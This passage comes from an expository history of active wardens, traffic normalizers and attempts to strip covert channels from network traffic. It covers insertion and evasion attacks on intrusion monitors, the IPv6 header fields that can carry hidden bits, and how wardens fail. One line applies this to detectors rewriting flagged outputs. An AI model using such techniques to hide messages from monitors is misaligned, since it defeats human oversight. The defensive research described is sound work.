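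Both proposals rely on a channel that the warden can't alter. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, questioned whether such a channel can physically exist. They showed that when a hidden channel has no secret key, the number of errors needed to disrupt it grows no faster than the square root of the carrier's length, so the warden has to change a smaller proportion of a longer carrier. If 100 errors are enough for a carrier of 10,000 bits, then on the same scale 1,000 are enough for a million bits, and the error rate drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

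In the channel that Craver and colleagues studied, spreading a message over a longer carrier makes it more fragile, although this normally makes a message more reliable. The transmitted bits have to look like coin flips, so the sender must use all possible strings equally often. An ordinary error-correcting code uses only a small set of very different strings, so that the receiver can match a damaged string to the nearest valid one. Unless a secret key disguised the code, the warden would notice that only those strings appeared. Each hidden message instead has its own large region of strings, and the sender picks one string from that region at random. The warden succeeds if his changes push the string into another region.

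Craver and colleagues explained why a small change is usually enough by comparing a region to a ball. In *n* dimensions, a random point inside a ball of radius *r* lies at an average distance of *r*/(*n* + 1) from the surface. That is a quarter of the radius in three dimensions, but about a thousandth in a thousand dimensions. A string of a thousand bits is like a point in a thousand dimensions, so nearly all strings lie close to a border. Craver and colleagues found that, whatever the code, the warden could corrupt the great majority of transmissions by changing the right one or two bits.

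Li and Craver's law also holds when the warden can only add noise at random, and when the hidden message has a fixed length, however long the carrier. Filler explains in his dissertation that under an older square-root law, for passive wardens, the amount a sender can hide without the warden noticing grows only with the square root of the carrier's size. Li and Craver's law is separate from this one and applies even if the warden never notices anything.

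Correspondents without a shared key usually want to exchange one first. This favours the warden, because a single wrong bit can ruin a key. Li and Craver concluded that he can delay this first exchange indefinitely with an error rate that shrinks towards zero. He can therefore stay well within the distortion legitimate users will accept.

The law doesn't apply to correspondents who already share a key. Craver and colleagues also assumed exactly random bits in their earlier calculations, and left open whether a sender could do better with bits that only look random to a warden with limited computing power. The warden also has to keep adding errors. *Capacity limits of pseudorandom channels in deception problems* (2015) includes a protocol that improves the correspondents' chances if he pauses. Once they have exchanged a key, they can hide where their later messages are, and the law no longer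 applies. Rewriting outputs only when a detector flags them would create such a pause whenever the detector missed a message.

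## Traffic normalizers and ambiguous packets, 1998 to 2003

### Monitors that misread packets

Anderson's first condition for a warden who wants to block every hidden message was that he understand the communication at least as well as the correspondents do. The machines that monitored computer networks for attacks in the 1990s did not meet a similar condition. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that an attacker could send packets that such a machine would misinterpret but her target would process as she intended.

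These machines are network intrusion detection systems, or monitors for short. A monitor copies packets as they pass, searches the copies for signs of an attack, and raises an alarm if it finds any. In the prison story, it would be a passive warden. It doesn't slow the traffic, and a few monitors on the main links can cover a whole site.

Most commercial monitors looked for fixed strings of text. One known attack on web servers used a program called "phf", so a monitor might search every web request for those three letters. The search works only if the monitor and the server assemble the same request from the same packets. Ptacek and Newsham described two attacks that prevent this. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds packets that the monitor accepts but the server rejects, so the monitor's copy has stray letters in the middle of "phf". In an evasion attack, the attacker sends packets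 that the server accepts but the monitor rejects, so the monitor's copy is missing part of the request.

Such differences were easy to find. Packets carry a checksum, a number calculated from their contents that lets the receiver detect damage. Most operating systems discarded a packet with a wrong checksum, but some older ones might accept it, so a monitor had to apply the right rule for each machine. Even a complete list of operating systems wouldn't have been enough, because a computer that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept, and nothing in the packets shows that this has happened.

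Ptacek and Newsham tried their attacks on four of the most popular monitors on the market, and all four were vulnerable to every type. None correctly reassembled fragments, the pieces that computers split a packet into when it is too large for a link. Vern Paxson of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described several of the same attacks at about the same time.

In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) separated the problems that a better monitor could solve from those it couldn't. A carefully programmed monitor can reassemble fragments. But if two fragments overlap and their contents differ, some operating systems keep the data that arrived first, and others choose by the fragments' position in the packet. The monitor can't determine from the traffic alone which version the receiver will use. It also needs a map of the network beyond it to determine whether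 a packet will reach the receiver.

Their main example uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which numbers the data in a connection so that the receiver can put it in order and the sender can resend anything lost. An attacker sends two different letters for each of four positions, as if resending lost data. One set spells "nice" and the other "root", the name of the administrator's account on many computers. Some receivers keep the first letter they get for a position and others keep the second. The attacker can also make some packets expire after they pass the monitor but before they reach the receiver.

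Two candidates for each of four letters give 16 possible words, including "rice" and "noot". The monitor could track all of them, which Handley and colleagues call bifurcating analysis, but the number doubles with each additional letter and exceeds a million at twenty letters.

A monitor could instead raise an alarm whenever it found contradictory data. Handley and colleagues objected that this would cause false alarms, because legitimate traffic also contains a good deal of contradictory data. Even a correct alarm would show only that somebody might be attempting an attack, not which attack.

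### Scrubbers and normalizers

The alternative was to put a device in the path of the traffic to remove the ambiguity before the packets reached the monitor or the receiver. In the four-letter example, this device, called a traffic normalizer, could keep the first letter it received for each position and overwrite any later one that differed. The attacker's packets would then spell "noct", which is neither of her words, but the monitor and the receiver would both get it. This works without any information about her intent. An honest sender who resends lost data sends the same data again, so the rule doesn't alter his traffic.

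Two groups had this idea at the same time, according to Handley and colleagues. Malan, Watson, Jahanian and Howell presented their version in 2000 as a protocol scrubber, and concentrated on contradictory retransmissions like the ones above. *Protocol Scrubbing* (Watson, Smart and colleagues, 2004), the later journal version, describes two devices. The transport scrubber converts ambiguous traffic so that every receiver interprets it the same way. The fingerprint scrubber makes it harder for an outsider to identify a protected machine's operating system.

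The fingerprint scrubber deals with information that nobody meant to send. Operating systems compose packets in different ways, and an outsider can use those differences to identify which system sent a packet. The scrubber removes the differences, whether or not an outsider has started looking for them.

A normalizer, like a firewall, sits between a site and the internet and changes what gets through. A firewall blocks access to some of the machines inside, while a normalizer allows the access but puts the traffic in a form that the monitor can interpret. One box can do both jobs. Handley and colleagues mostly left the firewall's work aside and tried to find every ambiguity that a normalizer could remove.

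### Walking through the header

Their method was to go through the header of each protocol one field at a time. For each field, they asked:

1. What values can the field take, and what do they mean?
2. How could an attacker exploit the different values?
3. What could a normalizer do about it?
4. What would that do to the protocol's end-to-end semantics, meaning what the protocol promises the two communicating machines?

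They restricted the search to four protocols, because no monitor could keep track of what every application on every machine was doing. The Internet Protocol (IP) gets packets to the right address. TCP and the simpler User Datagram Protocol (UDP) carry data for applications, and the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP) carries error reports and diagnostic messages. The search produced 73 normalizations: 24 for IP, 38 for TCP, 2 for UDP and 9 for ICMP. A program called norm, about 4,800 lines long, carried out 54 of them. The other 19 were still unwritten or untested. Each site could switch most of the 73 on or off.

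Many of the rules guarded against attacks that looked very unlikely, and some against no known attack. Handley and colleagues chose to "normalize everything that we can see how to correctly normalize". Ambiguities in packets are subtle enough that a designer will probably overlook some ways to exploit them. If the normalizer stops the sender from varying a field, an attack that relies on varying it fails even if nobody foresaw it. This is an argument for unconditional rewriting, provided the designer understands the field well enough to change it correctly.

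Some fields are simple to normalize. The specification requires one bit in the IP header to be zero. If a sender sets it to one, some machines may discard the packet and others may accept it, so the normalizer sets the bit back to zero. It could also discard the packet for violating the specification, but Handley and colleagues preferred to clear the bit in case a future version of the protocol gave it a purpose. Connections that used the new feature would then continue without it, whereas discarding their packets would cut them off.

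Padding is a similar case. An IP header can end with a list of optional instructions, and the sender fills any space left at the end of the list with padding. Handley and colleagues couldn't see how an attacker would use these bytes against a monitor, but they included a rule to set them to zero, on the principle of normalizing even without a known attack. This doesn't affect honest users, because the specification tells the receiver to ignore the padding. The rule was one of 19 that norm did not yet carry out.

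The time-to-live field is harder to change safely because legitimate programs use it. It holds a number that each router, a machine that forwards packets between networks, reduces by one. When the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet, which stops lost packets from circulating forever. An attacker can set the number so that a packet passes the monitor but expires before it reaches the receiver.

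Handley and colleagues considered three remedies:

- The monitor could measure the number of routers between itself and every machine on the site, and ignore packets that would fall short. That would take a lot of memory at many sites, and the measurements would be wrong for a while whenever a route changed.
- It could listen for the error messages that routers send when they discard an expired packet. But routers usually limit how many of these they send, so the monitor might miss some.
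- The normalizer could raise any low value to a number greater than the longest path inside the site, so that every packet the monitor examined would have enough left to arrive.

They chose to have the normalizer raise low time-to-live values, which disrupts traceroute, a program network engineers use to find the path that packets take. Traceroute sends packets with low values so that they expire at successive routers, and each router reveals itself by reporting the loss. If the normalizer raises those values, the packets don't expire inside the site, and traceroute doesn't list the routers there. Some programs also search for a nearby machine by sending packets with steadily higher values, and to them, every machine on the site would appear to be right behind the normalizer. A more serious danger is that a routing fault could send packets in a loop that includes the normalizer. The normalizer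 would raise their values on every lap, so the packets could circulate indefinitely and use up the network's capacity.

The don't-fragment bit is another field that honest senders use. A router can split a packet that is too large for the next link into fragments, but if the sender has set this bit, the router discards the packet and reports the problem. If some links inside the site take only smaller packets than its internet link, an attacker can use the bit to choose which of her packets are discarded after the monitor has recorded them. The normalizer therefore clears the bit, so the routers split her large packets and deliver them.

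Honest senders set the bit to find the largest packet that can travel the whole path in one piece, a procedure called path MTU (maximum transmission unit) discovery. They send large packets with the bit set and reduce the size when a router reports that a packet is too large. Once the normalizer clears the bit, routers inside the site split these packets instead of reporting them, so the sender doesn't reduce the size. The data still arrives, but splitting and reassembling the packets takes extra work, and more of them may get lost. Handley and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be a serious problem on many networks.

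A packet that is already a fragment but has the don't-fragment bit set contradicts itself, so their rule was to discard it. Some real systems send such packets. Documentation from DragonFly BSD, an operating system whose firewall has a "scrub" function based on these ideas, highly recommends scrubbing all packets, with two exceptions. Some computers that share files over a network send and expect fragments with the bit set, which scrubbing properly rejects unless the administrator selects an option to clear the bit instead. Some multiplayer games also have trouble connecting when scrubbing is on.

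Whether a change is harmless can depend on the site as well as the field. Senders can set bits in the IP header to request a particular class of service from routers. Clearing these bits is safe at a site that doesn't use the classes, but disables the service at one that does. Handley and colleagues left such decisions to each site and warned that people tend to underrate the long-term value of end-to-end semantics and sacrifice them for short-term convenience.

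One of their rules dealt with an unintended leak from inside the site. Every IP packet carries an identification number, and many operating systems increased it by one for each packet they sent, whatever its destination. An outsider who exchanged packets with such a machine could tell from a gap in the numbers that it had also sent packets elsewhere. By forging some packets, the outsider could use those gaps to learn which services a third machine offered, without revealing his own address to it. Gligor's consecutively numbered programs had the same weakness. Handley and colleagues proposed that the normalizer encrypt the identification numbers, so that it could restore the originals when an error message quoted them.

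### Testing a device that should go unnoticed

A normalizer is difficult to test because most of its rules apply to packets that rarely or never occur in ordinary traffic, and because the machines at either end usually can't detect its changes. Handley and colleagues recorded some odd packets from real networks and generated others with attack tools. They could find no real examples for most of the rules, so they built an editor for recorded traffic and used it to create the anomalies.

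To test a rule, they ran an edited recording through norm and checked by hand that the output had changed as intended. They then ran the output through norm again, which had to leave it unchanged. They kept each pair of input and output recordings and repeated the tests automatically whenever they changed the program, in case a new rule had interfered with an old one.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a bit to zero is idempotent, and so is raising a low time-to-live to a fixed minimum. If a second pass through the normalizer changes a packet, either the first pass missed an irregularity or one rule produced a packet that another rule would alter.

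However, passing the test doesn't prove that the output is unambiguous, since a device that changed nothing would always pass. Two packets with the same meaning could also end up in different stable forms, and a sender could still signal by choosing between them. The inspection by hand therefore had to come first, and it could only check for changes the designers had thought of.

Handley and colleagues also tested whether a normalizer could keep up with a busy network. They took 100,000 packets, 88 percent of them TCP, from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's internet link and ran norm on a 1.1-gigahertz computer that cost less than $1,000. The program read the packets from one area of memory and wrote the results to another, so the figures exclude the time needed to receive packets from a network and send them on.

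| Traffic | Work done | Packets per second | Megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded packets | Copying only | 727,270 | 2,856 |
| Same packets with UDP headers in place of TCP | All checks | 378,000 | 1,484 |
| Recorded packets | All checks | 101,000 | 397 |
| Recorded packets, every TCP packet duplicated | All checks | 60,220 | 236 |

The checks made the program about seven times slower than plain copying, adding roughly 8.5 microseconds per packet. TCP accounted for most of the delay because the normalizer has to keep a record of every connection and compare each packet with it. But only 757 of the 112,308 changes Norm made to the 100,000 packets were to TCP. The rest were to IP, mostly simple ones such as raising the time-to-live or clearing the don't-fragment bit.

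A link that carries 100 megabits per second in each direction needs at most 200 in total, so 397 megabits per second left spare capacity. Handley and colleagues concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with such a link on ordinary hardware. A flood of small packets wouldn't overwhelm it either, because norm processed 626,400 UDP packets of 92 bytes per second, and a link of that speed can deliver only about 136,000.

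Fragments were harder for norm to handle. When the researchers split nearly all the traffic into pieces averaging 35.7 bytes and slightly shuffled their order, norm could take in 86 megabits per second. When they shuffled the order across 2,000 pieces, the rate fell to 41 megabits per second, because norm had to hold parts of 335 packets at once while it waited for the rest. An attacker could therefore send fragments faster than norm could reassemble them, and norm would have to discard some.

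### Restarts and full memory

Restarting a normalizer creates another problem, because it loses all its records of connections that are still running. Handley and colleagues called this the cold start problem. The scrubber of Malan and colleagues required every connection to begin with a handshake, the usual opening exchange. After a restart, it would treat connections already in progress as protocol violations and cut them off.

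Accepting every unfamiliar connection would be just as risky. An attacker could send packets from thousands of nonexistent connections, and the normalizer would fill its memory with records of them. Restarts are also too common to ignore. Administrators restart such devices to update their settings or free up memory, and an attacker may be able to crash one through a bug. An attacker can also keep a connection open until the next restart.

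The solution was to ask the machine inside the site, which still has its own record of the connection. It works as follows:

1. A packet arrives from a connection that the normalizer has no record of.
2. If it comes from inside the site, the normalizer trusts it and creates a record.
3. If it comes from outside, the normalizer removes the data and turns the packet into a "keep-alive", a routine query about whether a connection is still open. It passes this on and stores nothing.
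4. If the connection is real, the machine inside confirms it, and the normalizer creates a record when the confirmation passes through.
5. The outside sender gets no acknowledgement for the missing data and sends it again, as TCP requires.

If the connection doesn't exist, the machine inside rejects the query or doesn't answer, and the attacker uses none of the normalizer's memory. The method can safely discard real data only because TCP will resend it.

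Some information can't be recovered this way. TCP limits how much data a sender may have outstanding at once, and the normalizer uses that limit to judge whether the receiver will accept a packet. The header field for the limit goes up only to 64 kilobytes. To allow a higher limit, two machines set a multiplier during the handshake. Later packets don't include it, so a normalizer that restarts mid-connection has no record of it. Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer it. A site could keep the records in permanent storage, or the normalizer could remove the multiplier from every handshake in advance. Removing it would slow down fast, long-distance connections all the time to guard against an occasional restart.

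A normalizer also has to delete old connection records, or its memory slowly fills up. One machine can end a TCP connection abruptly with a reset packet, but the reset may get lost, or the other machine may reject it. If the normalizer deletes its record too early, an attacker can continue the connection while the normalizer has no record of it. The normalizer therefore sends a keep-alive here too, directly after the reset. A machine that has closed the connection responds with its own reset, and the normalizer deletes the record only after receiving that response.

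An attacker can also try to fill the normalizer's memory with fragments of packets that she never completes, but the normalizer can limit the space for fragments and discard the oldest. An occasional loss is acceptable because IP doesn't guarantee that every packet will arrive. Floods of TCP traffic are harder to handle because the normalizer has to store data that the receiver hasn't yet acknowledged, so that it can tell whether a later copy is different. *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization* (Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson, 2008) still described detecting such differences reliably as a particularly challenging step.

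Handley and colleagues had the normalizer monitor its own memory use. If it appeared to be under attack, it would create new TCP records only when a machine inside the site sent something, which limited the attacker to connections that real machines had accepted. It could also drop connections that were making no progress. Some honest users would get worse service during these measures. Overloading the processor was less dangerous than exhausting the memory, because it slowed traffic but didn't let ambiguous packets through.

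A monitor and a normalizer also fail differently. Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that a monitor is bound to "fail open", meaning that if an attacker crashes it, traffic continues unmonitored. A normalizer stands in the path of the traffic, so it can "fail closed" and let nothing through that it hasn't processed. But an attacker who exhausts the normalizer may be able to make it cut off the site's legitimate connections, even if none of her own packets reach their target.

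### Ambiguity that remains

Some ambiguities depend on the application. TCP lets a sender mark a point in the data as urgent. In an example from Handley and colleagues, a sender marks the "b" in "robot" as urgent. The receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on one of its settings. Both readings follow the rules, and the normalizer can't tell which setting is in use, so it can't correct the packet. It would leave the packet unchanged on every pass, so the second-pass test wouldn't reveal a problem.

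This case probably did little harm in practice. In every protocol the researchers knew of, the setting stayed the same for the whole connection, so a monitor could follow both readings from beginning to end. An attacker couldn't multiply the readings as she could with contradictory letters. Still, the researchers concluded from it that normalizers were "not an all-encompassing solution".

The normalizer's position also leaves a gap, because the device cleans incoming traffic before it reaches the monitor but outgoing traffic only afterwards. A compromised machine inside the site could therefore use ambiguous packets to attack somebody outside without the local monitor recognizing the attack. Handley and colleagues suggested putting a normalizer on each side of the monitor, or using a single device for both normalizing and monitoring.

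They offered no remedy for an attacker who controls both machines in a connection. In that case, they wrote, a monitor or normalizer can do little to stop the machines from communicating by encryption or some other hidden channel. The method for handling resets also fails. It works when the attacker controls only one machine, because the other's reset is still genuine, but an attacker who controls both can fake the closing of a connection and then carry on using it.

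Most of the normalizers' rules assume that the receiving machine is a victim. The attacker wants it to do something harmful, and it interprets packets according to its software. Simmons's two prisoners, by contrast, were working together and could agree beforehand on a meaning for any feature of a letter. Padding, for example, is unambiguous to an ordinary receiver, which ignores it, but an accomplice can modify his machine to read it. A packet can therefore have one interpretation under the protocol and a second that only the accomplices know.

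Handley and colleagues acknowledged that padding could serve as a covert channel, but added that many other header fields could too, and that stopping them was "not a normalizer task". Their rules would still close some of these channels, because setting the padding and the must-be-zero bit to zero destroys whatever a sender put there. The researchers never measured how much hidden information could still get through, and had no reason to, since they had designed the normalizer to protect a monitor. Other engineers soon built wardens specifically to stop hidden channels.

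### Mapping the machines instead

If the monitor lacks information about how each receiver will interpret a packet, it could be given that information. Handley and colleagues had considered this in 2001. One option was to run the detection software on every machine, where it could observe directly what the machine did with its packets. That would resolve the ambiguity, but a few devices would no longer be enough to protect a whole site, and the arrangement could be difficult to manage.

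Another option was to give the monitor a database of the network's layout and every machine's behavior. Handley and colleagues doubted that anyone could build one for a large site. Even with the database, the monitor would need a model of how each version of each operating system and application behaved, which they called "potentially an immense task".

In 2003, Shankar and Paxson presented a practical version called Active Mapping. It sends test packets to the machines on a network and builds a profile of each one, covering the path to it and how it resolves ambiguities in IP and TCP. When an ambiguous packet arrives, the monitor uses the profile of the destination machine to interpret it. If that machine keeps the first of two contradictory letters, so does the monitor. Paxson had also helped develop the normalizer. Active Mapping avoided the normalizer's main disadvantages because it added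 very little work while traffic was flowing and didn't interfere with the protocols' guarantees to users.

The profiles have to stay accurate, though. A machine may get a new operating system, or a route may change and alter the number of routers a packet passes through, which was one of the 2001 objections to measuring time-to-live. Until somebody maps the network again, the monitor will misinterpret some packets. A normalizer depends less on such details because it raises every low time-to-live to a value high enough for any path on the site.

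Normalization remained in use. The code of Snort 3, a later intrusion detection system, in a copy hosted by DragonFly BSD, counts how often it changes the time-to-live, the don't-fragment bit and the reserved bit that must be zero. Mapping can't replace normalization for an overseer worried about hidden messages. He can use mapping to learn how an honest machine will interpret a packet, but an accomplice's machine can behave normally during the tests and still read the padding. Because a monitor that uses mapping leaves packets unchanged, traceroute and path MTU discovery continue to work, but a message in the padding also arrives intact.

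## Active wardens against hidden channels in Internet traffic, 2002 to 2007

In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) took on the removal of hidden messages, which Handley and colleagues had said was not a normalizer's job. They presented their work at a workshop in 2002, a year after the normalizer paper. Researchers had discussed active wardens for nearly two decades, but Fisk and colleagues knew of no published implementation that could stop hidden messages as they crossed a network. Their warden worked as part of a firewall, on fast links and without supervision. They also wrote software that hid messages in the protocols the warden handled.

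The team wanted to avoid relying on detection. According to a web page from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the team was developing its wardens, an attack may already have done substantial damage by the time a defender detects it and reacts. This applies especially to a leaked password or key, which nobody can take back. The team planned unconditional rewriting, in which all traffic would pass through wardens that altered it whether or not anything looked suspicious.

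### How much fidelity users need

A device that alters every message needs a limit on how much it may change. Fisk and colleagues called their limit minimal requisite fidelity, the degree of fidelity that still satisfies legitimate users but destroys hidden content. The censor's change to "deceased" met that standard, but no edit to the spies' cigar orders could have, because the tobacconist needed the same details that carried the hidden message.

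Mazurczyk and colleagues later described the idea as the level of noise from the warden that the communicating parties will accept. This covers only half of the original definition, because a warden could stay within that level and still leave a hidden message readable.

How a warden finds the right level depends on whether computers or people interpret the carrier. Fisk and colleagues called network headers structured carriers, because a published specification defines what each field means and computers follow it. They called images unstructured carriers, because no document defines which details matter, so a warden has to go by what people notice. *A Pattern-based Survey and Categorization of Network Covert Channel Techniques* (2014) restates the distinction as one between carriers interpreted by machines and those interpreted by humans. *Covert Channels in IPv6* (Lucena, Lewandowski and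 Chapin, 2005) classes natural language as an unstructured carrier.

Adding noise works well on unstructured carriers such as photographs. If a warden slightly changes the brightness of every dot, viewers see the same picture, but a message hidden in the fine detail may not survive. The same treatment can ruin a packet, because changing one bit of the destination address sends it to the wrong machine, and changing one bit of the length makes the receiver look for the end of the data in the wrong place.

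The structure of packet headers also gives the warden an advantage. If the specification shows that a field makes no difference to the receiver, the warden can replace the whole field and destroy anything hidden in it. In a photograph, the warden can add only as much noise as people won't notice, which leaves some capacity for hidden data.

Fisk and colleagues therefore claimed "high assurance" that a warden could completely eliminate "certain" hidden channels in structured carriers. The wording on the Los Alamos page is "any" instead of "certain", but the reasoning supports only the narrower claim. Some header fields, such as the time-to-live, have several legitimate values, and a sender can signal by choosing among them. A sender can also hide signals in the images and text that packets carry, or in the packets' timing, and changing the headers won't remove those signals.

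Murdoch and Lewis made a similar assessment in *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP* in 2005. They thought an active warden could remove most, if not all, messages hidden at the TCP and IP level, but would struggle to remove messages hidden in images without damaging the images. They added that an organization might not want such a warden because it can slow traffic, may need a lot of memory, and may make changes that reveal to users that somebody suspects them.

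### From a specification to a safe rewrite

An example of this reasoning comes from version 6 of the Internet Protocol (IPv6), the successor to the version that most of the internet then used. When a sender splits a large packet, each piece carries a fragment header with a field of eight reserved bits. Lucena and colleagues explain that the sending machine sets these bits to zero and the receiving machine ignores them.

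An honest receiver ignores the field, so the warden can change its value without affecting legitimate users. An accomplice can still read the field, so it could carry eight hidden bits per fragment, or a 128-bit key in 16 fragments. If the warden sets the field to zero in every fragment, it can no longer carry hidden data.

Random bits would destroy the message equally well, but writing zeros leaves honest senders' packets unchanged, because those senders already write zero. The warden doesn't have to correct anything else in the header, because IPv6 dropped the header checksum that IPv4 used. The main drawback is that if a later version of the protocol gives the eight bits a purpose, the warden will disable that feature until somebody updates its rules.

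The same header contains a fragment offset, which gives the piece's position in the original packet. The receiver needs this number to reassemble the packet, so a warden that set it to zero would ruin the data. The bits alone don't distinguish the two fields, so the warden's designer has to learn the difference from the specification.

A warden can't set every free field to a fixed value. The number at which a TCP connection starts counting its data, for example, has to be hard to guess, or an outsider could hijack the connection. The warden can replace this number with a random one of its own, but it must then translate between the two in both directions until the connection ends, much as Desmedt's warden had to adjust the sender's answers.

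### Twenty-two channels in IPv6

Lucena, Lewandowski and Chapin of Syracuse University searched the IPv6 specifications for places where a sender could hide data. They found 22 storage channels, six in the main header and 16 in the optional extension headers that can follow it. They estimated that the channels' capacities ranged from less than one bit per packet to thousands of bytes. They did not study timing channels.

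They then considered how three kinds of active warden would handle these channels. A stateless warden examines one packet at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones. At its most cautious, it only enforces the specification, for example by clearing fields that must be zero. It can do this continuously without risk to legitimate communication.

A more aggressive stateless warden also changes values that the specification allows. This closes more channels, but honest users lose something. The table gives some examples from Lucena and colleagues.

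| Part of the packet | Hidden data per packet | Aggressive rewrite | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic class, which requests a kind of service | Up to 8 bits | Set to zero | Routers can't provide the service |
| Flow label, which groups related packets | 20 bits | Set to zero | Routers can't use the grouping |
| Hop limit, the IPv6 name for time-to-live | Less than 1 bit | Reset to a fixed value, such as 255 | Packets caught in a loop may circulate forever |
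| Unknown extension header | Depends on its length | Remove it | New kinds of header don't work until the warden's rules include them |
| Routing header, which lists machines to visit | Up to 2,048 bytes | Remove it | Senders can't choose a packet's route |

Some of these rewrites themselves break the IPv6 specification. For example, it forbids changing the flow label in transit, although Lucena and colleagues thought clearing it was unlikely to stop packets from arriving. Removing unknown headers has wider effects, because IPv6 gains new features through extension headers. A warden that accepts only the headers it recognizes would block those features.

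A stateful warden keeps a record of earlier packets, so it can close more channels with less disruption. One of the 22 channels uses an extra fragment that the receiver will discard. This fragment can look valid on its own, so a warden may need to compare it with the other fragments to detect that it doesn't belong.

However, *Trends and Challenges in Network Covert Channels Countermeasures* warns that storing and processing very large amounts of traffic may require more storage or computing power than is feasible. Norm, the normalizer that Handley and colleagues built, had already slowed sharply when it had to store many fragments at once.

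A network-aware warden is a stateful warden that also has a map of the surrounding network. It can change packets as a normalizer does, and it has the kind of information that Active Mapping collected for monitors. It can use the map to judge whether an address in a header is plausible, or how many more routers a packet has to pass.

### The 2006 prototype

Lucena and colleagues had only described these wardens. A year later, Lewandowski, Lucena and Chapin reported on a working prototype of a network-aware warden in *Analyzing Network-Aware Active Wardens in IPv6*. The US government had told all federal agencies to deploy IPv6 by June 2008, and the researchers worried that the protocol was spreading without matching security tools.

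The researchers built the warden into the operating system of a Linux router at the edge of a simulated site. Traffic from outside went through a firewall, then the warden, and then a monitor. They gave the warden a prefilled table of the site's addresses and their distances from the router, and assumed that on a real network another tool would supply this information.

The prototype dealt with two of the 22 channels: false addresses in the routing header and signals in the hop limit. It also dealt with one of the evasion attacks Ptacek and Newsham had described, in which packets pass the monitor but expire before reaching the receiver.

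#### False addresses

A routing header lists the addresses of machines that a packet should pass through, and routers mark each address as visited along the way. Each address takes up 128 bits, so a sender can put a lot of data there in place of real addresses. For a packet leaving the site, the warden checked that:

1. Every address was an ordinary public address for a single machine, which in IPv6 began with the bits 001.
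2. Every address marked as visited belonged to a router inside the site, since the packet had not yet been anywhere else.
3. No address still to be visited was inside the site, since the packet would then have to come back.

For incoming packets, the warden reversed the second and third checks. Addresses the packet had already visited had to be outside the site, and addresses it had yet to visit had to belong to routers inside it.

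When a packet failed a check, the researchers preferred to remove the hidden data and let the packet continue, because dropping it would usually break the legitimate communication. This approach rewrites only packets that fail a check, whereas the Los Alamos plan was to alter everything. So a false address that passes all the checks reaches the accomplice intact.

The first check catches at least 87.5 percent of naive attempts. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so if the hidden data is random, as encrypted data appears to be, a block of it will begin with 001 only one time in eight, and the warden will catch it the other seven. If the sender inserts *n* blocks, all of them have to pass, so the chance of catching her is 1 − 1/8^*n*, or 98.4 percent for two blocks and 99.8 percent for three.

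Lewandowski and colleagues calculated the 87.5 percent from the address format rather than measuring it. It applies to a sender who doesn't know about the warden, whom they called a blind adversary. The check restricts only three of an address's 128 bits, so a sender who knows about it loses very little by complying, and the warden has to rely on its map to stop her.

#### Hop limits

A network-aware warden can also use its map to set the hop limit. A normalizer without one risks endless loops if it sets a high value and lost packets if it sets a low one. With the map, the warden can look up how far an incoming packet still has to go and set the limit just high enough for it to arrive. Every packet to the same machine then has the same value, so the field carries no signal, and a packet in a loop soon expires.

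If a packet's time-to-live value is already too low for it to reach the receiver, the warden drops the packet before it reaches the monitor. This defeats the evasion attack, because the monitor no longer records data that the receiver will never get. Traceroute run from outside would still have trouble, since its test packets are also meant to expire on the way.

Lewandowski and colleagues reported that the warden was 100 percent successful against hidden signals in incoming hop limits and against the evasion attack. Those results depend on an accurate map of the network, and a change of route can make the map temporarily wrong. This problem didn't arise in the prototype, because its table described a small network that the researchers controlled.

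#### Speed

The researchers aimed to add no more than 5 percent to the time a packet takes to travel to its destination and back. The largest increase they reported was 3.3 percent. A typical round trip went from 0.303 to 0.313 milliseconds, and the result was the same whether the simulated site had 10 addresses or 1,000. For packets of 4,096 bytes, the increase was 0.5 percent, because the larger packets took more time to travel but the same time to check.

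The warden added about a hundredth of a millisecond. The percentage looks high only because the test network was so small. On a connection with a 50-millisecond round trip, the same delay would add about 0.02 percent.

These tests were less demanding than the ones for norm, though. They measured the delay to individual packets, with ten measurements per setting, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledged that the network didn't produce much traffic. The warden also didn't reassemble fragments, which had slowed norm the most. The researchers didn't examine what would happen if an attacker flooded the warden or took control of it.

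### Traffic on its way out

The prototype was weaker on outgoing traffic, which matters more if the aim is to stop secrets from leaving. The warden's map covered its own site but not the rest of the internet, so it often couldn't determine how far a departing packet had to travel. It could reset the hop limit to a high number, as a normalizer would, but this carried the same risk of packets looping endlessly.

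The routing header had a similar gap. A sender inside the site could list false addresses outside the site and leave them marked as not yet visited. The warden had no map to check them against.

Lewandowski and colleagues proposed a second warden at the destination, with a map of the network there. When traffic from the first warden's network arrives, the second warden can set the hop limit exactly and check whether the remaining addresses belong to real routers. The sender would then have to know the addresses of the destination's routers and use only those.

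This arrangement requires cooperation from whoever runs the other network, who may be the accomplice. It also assumes that the accomplice reads the packets after the second warden has cleaned them. Lewandowski and colleagues note that the receiver of a hidden message can observe it anywhere along the packet's path. An accomplice listening between the two wardens could read whatever the first one had let through.

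Even with both wardens in place, a sender could hide data in the order in which she listed real routers. If the destination has *r* routers, each position in the list can carry log₂ *r* bits instead of the 128 bits of a freely chosen address, so the capacity falls by a factor of 128/log₂ *r*. With 16 routers, each position carries 4 bits, a 32-fold reduction.

Lewandowski and colleagues call this drop dramatic, and for a large file it would be. But a header listing 16 addresses could still carry 64 bits, so two packets could carry a 128-bit key. The warden can't close the remaining channel by checking addresses, because every address is genuine. It would have to take away the sender's choice of route, which is the purpose of the routing header.

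In 2007, the internet's standards body deprecated the type of routing header that the prototype had checked, and modern systems discard packets that contain it, according to IPFYI's *IPv6 Attack Vectors and Defenses*. Attackers could use the header to get around firewalls or to bounce a packet through many machines and multiply the traffic. Lewandowski and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that a site could defeat such channels by disabling the header, if it didn't mind losing the function. Once everyone gave up the function, the channel closed and the address checks were no longer needed.

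### Packets that a warden may not change

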